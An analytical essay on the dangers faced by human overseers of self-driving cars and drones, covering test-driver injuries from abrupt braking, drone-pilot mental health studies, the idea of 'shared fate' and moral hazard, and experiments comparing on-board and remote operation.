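A crash may hurt a tired safety driver but not a tired remote assistant. But safety drivers also get hurt when the car hits nothing and they have made no mistake.

### Injuries without a crash

In August 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reported at least 24 injuries to people testing self-driving cars for Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, based on injury records that employers file with OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026) reports 16 injuries among Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox. The injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, mostly from abrupt braking or sudden steering.

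Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no apparent reason. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes a driver who missed 175 days after a Waymo car braked hard for children in its path. When another Waymo car unexpectedly reversed, its steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

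Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary. That is fair when children are in the road, since a car should stop for them even if this hurts the person inside, but it does not excuse braking for no reason. BGR reports at least two more Waymo cases with no clear reason for the braking, and Zoox drivers described cars that braked for debris that wasn't there. An internal fault sometimes shuts down the whole self-driving system, which can stop the car abruptly even at high speed.

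A safety driver can do little to avoid these injuries. A driver watching the road may see a child and brace for the stop, but has no warning when the car brakes for an obstacle the software has detected by mistake. Keeping a hand near the steering wheel, ready to take over, also risks getting it caught if the wheel spins.

Crash statistics miss most of these injuries because the car usually hit nothing. IIHS, for example, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers only after removing incidents with no real crash. This was right for a study of crashes, but it would also have excluded any case in which braking alone gave a safety driver whiplash.

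Crash data do include some injuries on board. In May 2024, a car hit a Waymo test car from behind on a Los Angeles freeway, according to The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind*. Waymo put the other car's speed at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone. The safety driver took over, stopped on the hard shoulder and left in an ambulance with back pain.

### How risky is the driver's seat?

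Waymo told TechCrunch that its cars had driven tens of millions of miles with human operators, and Zoox called its injuries minimal compared with its millions of test miles. Neither figure is precise enough to calculate an injury rate. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, but that total excludes miles driven with a safety driver.

Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. This increase doesn't show whether the risk per mile changed.

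Hours of work could replace miles, because employers also tell OSHA how many hours their staff worked at each site. The standard US injury rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. OSHA Lookup's *Zoox 385 FCB*, an unofficial copy of a 2024 filing, lists two injuries in 21,771 hours at a Zoox site in Foster City, California:

2 ÷ 21,771 × 200,000 = 18.4

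The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the rate for all US private industry at 2.3 that year. However, one fewer injury would have halved the Foster City rate, so that rate is too unstable to mean much. FastDOL's *ZOOX* gives a rate of 7.0 for a larger Zoox site in Las Vegas, with 159 employees, but does not state the year. The rate for private industry in Nevada was 3.0 in 2024.

Even the larger site's rate doesn't measure the risk of test driving, because it covers all the staff there and every kind of injury, so a mechanic's cut hand would count the same as a driver's whiplash. If all 159 employees worked full time, a rate of 7.0 would mean about 11 cases in a year. TechCrunch found at most eight injuries in Zoox's test cars over two years, so some of the 11 probably had other causes.

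The true number of injured test drivers is probably higher than 24. OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* explains that only employers of certain sizes in certain industries have to file, and only some of those have to describe individual cases. For 2024, OSHA received totals covering nearly 1.5 million injuries and illnesses, but descriptions of fewer than 690,000. Employers also don't have to record injuries that need only first aid and no time off, so a sore neck would not normally count.

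The records are good evidence that a safety driver's job can cause lasting injury, but they can't show whether it is more dangerous than driving a taxi, because that comparison requires an injury rate for test drivers alone.

### Deaths at the wheel and an accident at sea

Private drivers who supervise their own cars have suffered worse harm. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the road. In March 2018, Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, after his Tesla steered into a highway barrier. Both men were using Autopilot, Tesla's system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches. The NTSB found that both had relied on it too heavily.

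People who work beside an uncrewed craft can be in danger too. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine came on. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a malfunction caused it.

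Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed software failures and human error. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* quotes an account of what appears to be the same test, in which the drones left harbour with their engines in neutral as a precaution and were meant to stay under tow until well out to sea.

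The captain was close enough for the drone to capsize the boat, but was neither on board the drone nor overseeing it remotely. Uncrewed craft still need people to tow, launch, refuel and repair them. These people may have no way of stopping the machine, so they can face the same danger as an onboard overseer without the same control.

A few weeks later, in another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and a second one hit it from the side. According to Dawn, the second boat vaulted over the first one's deck and crashed back into the water. Both boats were uncrewed, but if a crew had been on deck, the collision could easily have killed someone.

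### What remote work removes

The U.S. Navy gives "minimizing risk to human life" as one purpose of its uncrewed vessels. Mining companies have a similar reason to run trucks and loaders from a control room, where staff are away from rockfalls, dust and heavy machinery.

The older US Air Force accident rates give a rough idea of how much danger remote operation removes in the air. At about 4 losses per 100,000 flying hours, a million hours of flying would destroy 40 MQ-9 drones, with no pilots on board to be killed. Crewed aircraft, at 0.4 losses per 100,000 hours, would suffer four losses in the same million hours, and some of their pilots would eject safely. The number of crews spared is probably much closer to four than to 40, because an MQ-9 that carried people would probably have more backups and fly fewer risky missions.

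Those figures are for accidents. The benefit is more obvious in combat, because shooting down a Predator over Iraq does not hurt its crew in Nevada.

Safety drivers ride in self-driving cars through the most hazardous part of development, when the software is still prone to braking for debris that isn't there, and companies remove them only afterward. Expansion also puts more safety drivers at risk, because companies test in new cities with people at the wheel.

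Training remote drivers can also endanger someone on board. A serious mistake by one of Vay's trainees could have hurt the safety driver in the car, but not the trainee at the desk.

### Psychological harm among drone crews

Overseers at a distance can still be harmed by what they see. The crew of an armed drone may watch someone for hours or days, kill that person, and then keep the camera on the scene to assess the result. Researchers have mostly looked for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person keeps reliving a terrible event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. A person can develop it after witnessing an event without having been in danger. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has not counted events seen only through electronic media as a cause of PTSD unless people see them as part of their work, so events that a drone crew sees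 on video can count.

*Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) is the most useful comparison of the two positions. Otto and Webber examined medical records from October 2003 to the end of 2011 for 709 drone pilots and for 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They counted 12 mental health outcomes, including PTSD, depression and anxiety.

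New cases arose at a rate of 25.0 per 1,000 drone pilots per year, 57% higher than the rate of 15.9 among pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences in age, length of service, number of deployments and past mental health problems, Otto and Webber found a rate only 10% higher among the drone pilots, with a margin of error from 10% lower to 50% higher.

The drone pilots had about as many recorded mental health problems as pilots whom the enemy could kill, so removing the physical danger did not obviously improve mental health. Medical records are an imperfect measure, though, because a diagnosis can stop pilots from flying, which gives them a strong reason to hide symptoms. The comparison is still fair if both groups hid symptoms equally, but nobody knows whether they did.

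Questionnaires identify more cases of PTSD than medical records do. In *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators. Of these, 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with less than 1% in medical records. The paper also cited rates of 10 to 18% among military personnel returning from deployment.

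This suggests that drone operators suffer less PTSD than troops sent to a war zone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The returning personnel did many different jobs, including fighting on the ground, and different researchers assessed them. A questionnaire can also indicate PTSD in someone whom a doctor would not diagnose with it. Otto and Webber's comparison better isolates the effect of the pilot's location, since both groups flew aircraft for the same air force.

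Neither study measured moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. People can suffer it without having been in danger, so it may describe the distress of killing from a distance better than PTSD does. Burnout comes from prolonged strain at work and does not require any single terrible event. The Predator squadron in Nevada had rotating shifts and too few crews, which could exhaust people who never fired a missile.

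### Remote assistants who see a crash

Remote assistants, whose job does not involve killing, may still see someone badly hurt, as at least one of Cruise's contractors apparently did in San Francisco. No known study examines how such workers cope afterwards.

A remote assistant may also encounter more crashes than a safety driver, because each assistant covers more cars. IIHS found about 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars. A safety driver who covers 100 miles a day for 250 days a year in an equally safe car would be in such a crash about once every 31 years. An assistant who covers 43 such cars and deals with all their crashes would encounter one every eight or nine months on average.

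These numbers are only illustrative, and most of the crashes would be minor. An assistant who joins after the impact may also see little of it. But Waymo's US team handles all of the company's collisions, so its members would encounter more than the average, and Waymo's staff in the Philippines far fewer. A company could offer counselling to everyone who handles a serious crash, and limit how many of these each person handles.

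### Passengers and people outside

The safety of passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles depends on how well the car drives, so moving the overseer off board does not by itself protect them. By March 2026, Waymo had published the following figures for its driverless cars and its estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash with a reported injury | Waymo | Expected for human drivers |
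|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 5 | 66 |
| Cyclist | 7 | 46 |
| Motorcyclist | 6 | 31 |

People outside these cars were evidently much safer than they would have been around human drivers. The figures can't show whether a safety driver would have prevented any of the 18 crashes, but in many serious crashes a safety driver could have done little. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that other drivers' mistakes caused the great majority.

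Hard braking can also hurt people behind the car, whether or not anyone is in the driver's seat. In its recall report to NHTSA, Zoox described an April 2024 collision in Las Vegas. A test car with a safety driver braked unnecessarily hard for a nearby cyclist, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked for a cat, and several cars then ran into the Waymo and each other, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*. No person was hurt.

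Zoox recalled its software in 2025 and says it fixed the defect behind the abrupt braking, but its test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. SlashGear points out that it is difficult to know whether this also happens on rides with passengers, because Zoox reports only employee injuries to OSHA. If a company removes its safety drivers and the cars keep braking as hard, passengers will suffer any whiplash, and the injuries recorded by OSHA will fall even though the braking has not improved.

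## Why might sharing the danger change how a person supervises?

We would naturally expect a safety driver, who could be hurt in a crash, to be more careful than a remote overseer. Writers on drones have relied on the same expectation for years, but they have seldom explained how sharing the danger would make people more careful or when it would fail to.

### From open question to accepted fact

In *Development of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Piloting System with Integrated Motion Cueing*, Hing and Oh (2008) described a cockpit on a platform that would tilt and turn with the drone. They wanted to learn, among other things, whether this sensation of sharing the aircraft's fate would change the risks a remote pilot took.

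Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) assumed that operators might manage risk differently with nobody on board, but pointed out that the pilot still has to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. Their paper, *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, advised a panel of the United Nations' civil aviation agency. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs later asked whether not sharing the aircraft's fate affects a pilot's decisions, and left the question open.

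Robert Joslin, who teaches aeronautics at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, was more confident in *Remote control* (2021). He was concerned about passengers. Under one proposal, airliners would carry one pilot, with a second on the ground ready to take over if the first collapsed. Some air taxis might have only a remote pilot. In both cases, the person deciding how much risk to accept might not be risking their own life. Joslin wrote that accident reports reveal a "laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" among remote pilots, and that this attitude has led to needlessly risky manoeuvres.

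*Mind Over Drone* (Ley and Carnaroli, 2026) treats the absence of shared fate as a recognised hazard. It suggests that this absence may make a pilot fly more aggressively, or correct a problem too late because the threat doesn't feel immediate. Either could happen, but a theory that covers both rashness and slowness can explain almost any mistake a remote pilot makes, so supporting it requires evidence that ordinary error can't explain equally well.

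Accident statistics are unlikely to provide that evidence. Joslin notes that the usual scheme for classifying human error in aviation does not directly cover shared fate, so investigators who use it may not record the problem even when it matters.

As a remedy, Joslin proposes "virtual shared fate", in which the control station would reproduce the aircraft's vibration, engine noise, glare and the smell of smoke. This confuses danger with information, because a pilot in a shaking seat can feel what the aircraft is doing but would still be unharmed if it crashed. Joslin reports that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when they feel motion, but this could be because the motion is informative or simply because it is unpleasant.

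Joslin also allows that shared fate does not protect passengers from a pilot who does not want to live. In 2015 a Germanwings pilot deliberately crashed an airliner, and someone on the ground with the power to take over might have prevented it.

### What crews said as their drones crashed

Joslin's evidence for the detached attitude is three quotations from US military accident transcripts. In one, which does sound detached, a pilot whose Predator will not climb calls it a pig, then says, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky."

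However, these quotations are not a fair sample. Two of the three appear in HuffPost UK's *This Is What Drone Pilots Really Say When They Crash*, which selected them from a list The Washington Post took from accident reports. HuffPost UK found the lines funny, and Military.com described most of those in a similar selection, *'Oops?* (2014), as "a little humorous". Editors who want entertaining quotations tend to choose flippant ones. The Washington Post's *War zones*, a 2014 investigation, identified 418 major crashes of US military drones between September 2001 and the end of 2013, and three remarks can't show how the crews in those crashes usually felt.

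Both selections also quote Major Richard Wageman, who saw tents beneath his falling Predator and was afraid he had killed someone. HuffPost UK includes the crew of a Hercules transport plane that collided with a drone over Afghanistan. The pilot, who could easily have died, said there was "a big frickin' hole in the airplane", so people evidently talk this casually whether or not they are in danger.

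A flippant remark also doesn't explain a crash. The first of Joslin's quotations, in which the crew of a Reaper are "in the soup", dates from 2012. It may come from a flight that crashed in Nevada that December, though neither selection identifies the flight. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, technicians had set up the pilot's throttle wrongly when they converted his console from flying Predators to flying Reapers. With the autopilot's altitude hold off, any setting below full power put the engine into reverse thrust. This happened five times in about 12 minutes, and the crew never worked out why. The pilot had already decided to return to base when the aircraft stalled. If the quotation comes from this flight, the crew were confused by the throttle fault rather than reckless.

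The investigators did list complacency among the factors. The pilot had asked a colleague to prepare the console, and the colleague did not test the throttle properly. The pilot then skipped the checklist that should have exposed the fault, more than an hour and a half before the crash. He might have checked the throttle himself if his own life had depended on it, so the investigation supports Joslin better than the quotation does. But the investigators also listed poor sensory feedback, and a pilot on board would probably have felt the reverse thrust.

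The pilot who complained about the climb may simply have been right. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a propeller fault caused a Predator to crash in Nevada in May 2013, the year of that quotation. The crews had checked that the angle of the propeller blades was within the normal range, but didn't notice that it never changed. "Falling out of the sky" can also be an urgent warning. The U.S. Air Force recorded a mission director using those words in August 2011 to tell another crew to take over a failing Predator immediately.

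The Washington Post found testimony that is more useful than any of the three quotations. After a crash in Iraq in 2007, a Predator instructor told investigators that crews knew they were "flying with some defective stuff, but we still do it". As with the Predator B at Nogales, the pilots might have refused to fly if they had been on board. But crews aboard other military aircraft also sometimes accept known defects in wartime.

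The Predator's safety record also improved without any change in the danger to its pilots, who flew it remotely. The rate of its most serious accidents fell from 13.7 per 100,000 flying hours in its first dozen years to 4.79 from 2009 onwards. The Air Force attributes the improvement to experience.

### What an hour of attention is worth

Someone might be careless with another person's safety because people have less reason to prevent a loss when somebody else bears it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963) illustrates it with fire insurance. A homeowner can't fully control whether a fire breaks out, but carelessness makes one more likely, and insurance reduces what the homeowner would lose. An overseer can't control when the machine fails either, but effort improves the chance of catching the failure.

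Suppose an overseer cares only about their own losses. Paying close attention is then worthwhile if

failure rate × rise in the chance of catching a failure × personal loss > cost of the effort

The left-hand side is what an hour of attention is worth to the overseer. An example with invented numbers shows how much danger might matter. The machine has one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. A casual overseer catches 60% of failures and an attentive one catches 90%. If nobody catches the failure, a safety driver suffers an injury they would count as a $1,000,000 loss, while a remote overseer loses a job worth $50,000.

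| Overseer | Calculation | Value of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | 1/10,000 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 | $30 an hour |
| Remote overseer | 1/10,000 × 0.30 × $50,000 | $1.50 an hour |

If close attention is tiring enough that either person would pay $10 an hour to avoid it, the safety driver watches the road and the remote overseer looks at their phone. (The safety driver might lose a job as well, which would add another $1.50.)

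Neither figure includes harm to anyone else. If each uncaught failure also cost strangers $5,000,000, an hour of attention would be worth another $150 to those strangers. The safety driver has no selfish reason to consider that benefit, so moral hazard exists on board too.

People can't make this calculation because they don't know the failure rate, so they judge it from experience. At one failure per 10,000 hours, about four in five overseers would get through a first year of 2,000 hours without seeing any. Many would conclude that failures hardly ever happen and put the figure below $30. Attention is also only partly a choice. Google's employees, for example, fell asleep at the wheel on a freeway. The model is therefore more useful for identifying when danger could matter than for predicting how well anyone will watch.

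Employers might monitor overseers' effort instead of relying on danger to motivate them. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) showed that an employer who cannot see a worker's effort can benefit from any extra signal of it. A camera pointed at the overseer's face provides such a signal every minute, in a car or at a desk, whereas a crash might provide one in several years.

### Where shared danger should and should not matter

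If the argument is right, it has five consequences that researchers could test.

1. Shared danger gives overseers a selfish reason to prevent only the harm that reaches the cab. A safety driver has a strong reason to look out for a stopped lorry, but less reason to worry about a child crossing the road. There should be some benefit to the child anyway, because a person watching for lorries will also see children. That benefit disappears when the overseer is already looking at the scene, as with the school bus in Austin.

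2. The effect fades as the machine improves. At one failure per million hours, attention is worth only $0.30 an hour to the safety driver and 1.5 cents to the remote overseer. If the effort costs $10 an hour, the remote overseer stops watching when failures become rarer than one per 1,500 hours, and the safety driver when they become rarer than one per 30,000. Danger makes a difference only between those two rates. With a worse machine both people watch, and with a better one neither does.

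3. People in danger should intervene needlessly more often. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the overseer $10 in trouble. Someone facing a $1,000,000 injury should stop the car for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, while someone facing a $50,000 loss should wait until the chance reaches 1 in 5,000. A study that counted only the failures people caught would make the frightened overseer look better than they were, since needless braking can injure people too.

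4. When protecting the occupants would endanger someone outside, an overseer on board should lean towards the occupants.

5. Danger should do nothing when the overseer cannot perceive the problem or has no time to act. Extra effort then doesn't raise the chance of catching the failure, so its value is zero however large the personal loss. Cruise's contractors in Arizona were in roughly this position while the robotaxi was dragging the pedestrian.

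### Protecting the people inside or the people outside

A choice between a passenger's life and a pedestrian's is rare on real roads, but milder versions are common. For example, a car passing a cyclist has to divide the available space between the cyclist and an oncoming lorry.

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed Americans about an extreme case, in which a self-driving car must sacrifice either its passengers or pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when people imagined riding in the car themselves, they preferred one that would protect its passengers. Frank and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of perspective more directly in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*. Taking the perspective of either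 the passenger or the pedestrian made people more willing to sacrifice the other.

The crashes in these surveys were imaginary, and a real overseer with one second to react may not weigh lives at all. The surveys are more relevant to unhurried decisions, such as how much room to leave for cyclists. If imagining themselves in the car changes people's judgement, being in it could plausibly do so too.

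Hobbs writes that pilots of crewed aircraft have a "manned mindset", in which they try to save the aircraft and the people in it, and that this may not carry over to drones. With nobody on board, a pilot is free to destroy the aircraft to protect people below. According to The Washington Post, military pilots deliberately flew drones with failing engines into mountainsides six times between 2006 and 2012, because military guidelines treated this as safer than a desperate attempt to reach an airfield. NASA planned for a similar choice when it used a drone to monitor wildfires in 2007, identifying more than 280 places where the aircraft could come down.

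Nobody would expect a pilot on board to aim for the mountain, and the remote pilots could do so with a clear conscience only because their aircraft were empty. If a drone carried passengers, its pilot would have to weigh their lives against those of people on the ground, with no personal stake in either. That might make the decision more impartial, but the passengers could reasonably prefer a pilot biased in their favour. Joslin cites surveys in which travellers were reluctant to fly without a pilot on board.

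### Fear, habit and concern for others

Danger may give an overseer a reason to watch, but it may also make them worse at watching. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook (1959) argued that people under strong emotion use fewer of the cues around them. This helps when the cues they ignore are irrelevant, but a safety driver terrified of a swerving lorry may not notice the motorcyclist alongside.

Remote overseers aren't necessarily calm, though. The Washington Post describes a pilot who flew a Predator drone into a 17,000-foot mountain in Afghanistan after a warning about high terrain. Investigators concluded that he was inexperienced, preoccupied with storm clouds and rushing to help troops on the ground. The troops' danger apparently narrowed his attention, even though he faced none himself.

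People also get used to danger, and research on risk compensation suggests that they take more risks when they feel better protected. Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) concluded that mandatory safety equipment had not reduced US road deaths, because drivers had responded by driving less carefully. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths. Gerald Wilde's *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982) went further, proposing that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it.

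This theory seems to support shared fate, since remote drivers have the most protection from a crash. But it also implies that a safety driver will relax once the car feels safe. The strongest versions of the theory, in which people return to exactly their old level of risk, are doubtful. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that wearing seat belts reduced US traffic deaths overall, with no significant sign that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. Partial adaptation seems more likely.

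Remote crews adapt as well. Several drone pilots told investigators that they were so used to losing the data link that they didn't get nervous unless it was down for more than a few minutes. This was mostly sensible, because the link usually returned within seconds, but a few drones never reappeared.

The model's selfish overseer is also unrealistic, because most people badly want to avoid killing anyone. When a Predator's engine seized near Jalalabad in April 2014, a crash posed no danger to its crew, but the U.S. Air Force reported that they used the camera to look for an unpopulated place to bring it down and chose a valley.

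This concern can change the result. Suppose each uncaught failure would also kill a stranger, and either overseer would give up $500,000 to avoid being responsible for that. At one failure per 10,000 hours, this adds $15 an hour to the value of attention for both. Including the risk of losing the job, attention is now worth $46.50 an hour to the safety driver and $16.50 to the remote overseer. Both figures exceed the $10 cost of the effort, so both people watch. If the failure threatens only people outside the vehicle, the $30 from the safety driver's own danger disappears, and both overseers have the same reason to pay attention.

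That equality holds only if the remote overseer cares as much about a stranger on a screen as the safety driver does about one seen through the windscreen. If distance makes the stranger seem less real, it reduces the $15 as well.

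## Do people supervise better in experiments when they share the danger?

A direct test would have people supervise the same machine under the same conditions, but with only some of them at risk of injury if it failed. No such experiment has turned up in the published research. In the closest experiments, people drive a car or fly a drone themselves rather than supervise it. The experiments that do frighten people involve no vehicle.

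### One car, driven from two places

*A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of driving the same real car: from the driver's seat, from a desk on a platform that reproduced the car's motion, and from the desk without that motion. Each participant drove in all three ways on a closed track about 50 metres long, following a lane, avoiding obstacles, braking and crossing bumps. People drove significantly worse from the desk than in the car, and the moving platform made no significant difference.

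Participants in the driver's seat probably did better than remote drivers because they could see and control the car better. The researchers limited remote driving to 11 km/h and told people in the car to keep to the same speed, with a safety driver checking. People in the car therefore had little to fear, so danger can hardly explain the result. Location can matter even when it barely changes the danger. If remote drivers also did worse at higher speeds, researchers would have to allow for their poorer view and control before attributing any of the difference to a lack of fear.

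In *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving*, Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison, using the same type of steering wheel and pedals in the car and at the desk. The video delay was about 120 milliseconds. Remote drivers drove more slowly, strayed further from the middle of the lane and corrected their steering more often. In a slalom between cones, they turned the wheel further and produced stronger sideways forces on the car.

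Remote drivers went slower, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety made people reckless. The lower speed doesn't prove they were cautious, since people also slow down when a task is difficult. The sideways forces may not indicate aggression, because people who can't feel a car lean may not know how hard they are cornering. How closely someone follows another car would be a better measure of the risk they accept, but these experiments tested driving between lines and cones.

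The participants also had something to do at every moment. Neither experiment could show whether danger keeps an idle overseer watching.

### Does a moving seat make remote pilots more careful?

Joslin claimed that motion makes remote pilots less aggressive. He based this on "numerous studies" but named none of them, and the studies he most likely meant do not show it.

Hing and Oh took the idea of shared fate from conversations with cognitive psychologists, but their own trials tested only equipment, and they left risk-taking to later experiments. They tilted a motion sensor by hand to see whether the cockpit followed, then replayed motion recorded on a model aircraft. The recording wrongly showed the aircraft pitching upwards for most of the flight, which pushed the cockpit to the limit of its travel.

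Two years later, Robuffo Giordano, Deusch and colleagues (2010) at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Germany tested 16 people in *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs*. Each participant sat in a cabin on the end of an industrial robot arm and flew a small four-rotor drone, either real or simulated, using the picture from its camera. They had to fly a few metres and hold the drone within a 3-centimetre box for three seconds. Four could not do it, which left 12.

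In some trials the cabin tilted with the drone, at three times the drone's angle, and in others it stayed still. In a third set, the cabin's motion indicated the direction of the target, which did not help. Stick movement in the table is the stick's average distance from its centre, where 1 is as far as it goes forwards or sideways.

| Drone | Measure | Cabin tilts with drone | Cabin still |
|---|---|---|---|
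| Real | Time to finish | 67.7 seconds | 66.7 seconds |
| Real | Stick movement | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| Simulated | Time to finish | 60.4 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
| Simulated | Stick movement | 0.085 | 0.110 |

When the cabin tilted, people used the stick 13% more gently with the real drone and 22% more gently with the simulated one. They did not finish any sooner, and with the simulated drone they took longer. Robuffo Giordano and colleagues attribute the gentleness to shared fate, saying people were more careful "as if they were piloting from onboard".

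A simpler explanation is that every push on the stick also tilted the participant, so steering gently made the ride more comfortable. The experiment could not measure how willing participants were to risk the drone, because software took over whenever the drone came too close to a wall. Robuffo Giordano and colleagues also describe shared fate as a consequence of better situation awareness, so even on their account the cause is information rather than danger.

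A later experiment involving two of the same researchers found that motion had the opposite effect on stick movement. In *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (Venrooij, Lächele and colleagues, 2014), people tried to hold a simulated vehicle steady in gusts from the side. With motion, they held it steadier and moved the stick more. This makes sense, because a pilot who feels a gust can counter it, but it also means stick movement is a poor measure of aggression.

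None of these experiments measured risk-taking, so they don't support Joslin's claim. An experiment that measured it might let pilots choose between a quick route close to obstacles and a slower, clear one. Even that would only test pilots who fly by hand. Someone supervising a drone that cruises smoothly on autopilot for eight hours would feel very little from a moving seat unless the aircraft did something unusual. The motion might then alert them, but again by giving them information.

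### Waiting for an electric shock

Psychologists can make people anxious fairly safely by telling them that an electric shock may come at any moment. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, did this to 22 healthy volunteers during a dull task. A symbol appeared every two seconds, and the volunteers had to press the space bar for an equals sign but not for a letter O, which appeared less than 10% of the time. Periods with a threat of shock alternated with safe periods, each lasting under two minutes.

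Under threat, the volunteers correctly held back 79% of the time, compared with 70% when they were safe. They responded to the equals signs equally quickly and accurately in both conditions. Their minds wandered to unrelated matters less often under threat, but they had more anxious thoughts, so they thought about the task no more than when they were safe.

Later experiments only partly support this finding. Aylward and Robinson (2017), in *Towards an emotional ‘stress test’*, tested 157 people in a single session and again found that threat made them better at withholding responses, but it also slowed the responses they did make. Aylward, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition*, used a version of the task with emotional stimuli at two public science events, with 46 and 55 participants. Threat slowed these participants without making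 them better at withholding responses. The benefit is probably real, but it seems to depend on the details of the task, and some of it may come from taking longer to respond.

This task resembles the work of a remote assistant who approves one sound plan after another and has to hold back when a bad one appears. A safety driver, by contrast, does nothing for hours and then has to act. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon think anxiety helped people hold back, and they note that freezing is a well-established sign of anxiety. If they are right, fear might help the remote assistant, who is in no danger, more than it helps the safety driver.

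Anxiety also has drawbacks. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* (Robinson, Vytal and colleagues, 2013) reviewed experiments that used the threat of shock. It found that threat made people's brains react more strongly to sights and sounds, which could help an overseer notice a hazard, but impaired working memory, which holds information in mind for a few seconds. *When Threat Comes from Within* describes two experiments in which people did worse at recalling things, and at judging whether numbers were odd or even, when they merely expected something unpleasant. A safety driver needs working memory to keep track of children who have disappeared behind a parked van.

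Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon cite work by Cain and colleagues in which threat made people worse at demanding visual searches but did not affect easy ones. An anxious overseer could therefore have particular trouble at a busy junction.

These results are difficult to apply to a vehicle, because people received shocks however well they did the task, so paying attention could not protect them. The experiments therefore show how anxiety affects thinking, but not how hard people will work to avoid being hurt, which is what the argument about moral hazard concerns.

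The experiments were also short. In the one with 22 volunteers, a letter O appeared about every 23 seconds, and the whole task took about 15 minutes. People usually get worse over longer watches, a decline that Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace to laboratory work that Mackworth published in 1948. But on the shock experiment's task, people usually make fewer errors with repetition. The volunteers received two shocks during the task and rated their anxiety under threat at 5 out of 10, whereas a safety driver who has gone a year without a crash may not feel anxious at all.

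### Taking over in a simulator and on a motorway

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, timed how long drivers took to respond when a voice asked them to take control from the software or hand it back. Twenty-six people did this in a simulator, where they had nothing to fear from a crash, and 12 did it in a Tesla on English motorways, where the danger was real.

| Request | Simulator (median) | Motorway (median) |
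|---|---|---|
| Take control from the software | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Hand control to the software | 4.20 seconds | 3.18 seconds |

The motorway drivers took control about 1.5 seconds sooner than the simulator drivers, possibly because danger made them more alert. But they also handed control to the car about a second sooner, which danger gave them no obvious reason to do, so something else probably made them faster at both. The two groups were different people, and the motorway drivers had extra driver training. They could also take over by braking or steering, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touch screen. If these differences slowed both responses in the simulator by the same amount, danger could explain only about half a second of the 1.5-second difference.

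Eriksson and colleagues also designed the experiment to avoid urgency. They told participants to respond only when they felt it was safe, and a safety driver sat beside each motorway driver. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so participants had no time to become inattentive and never had to notice a problem unprompted.

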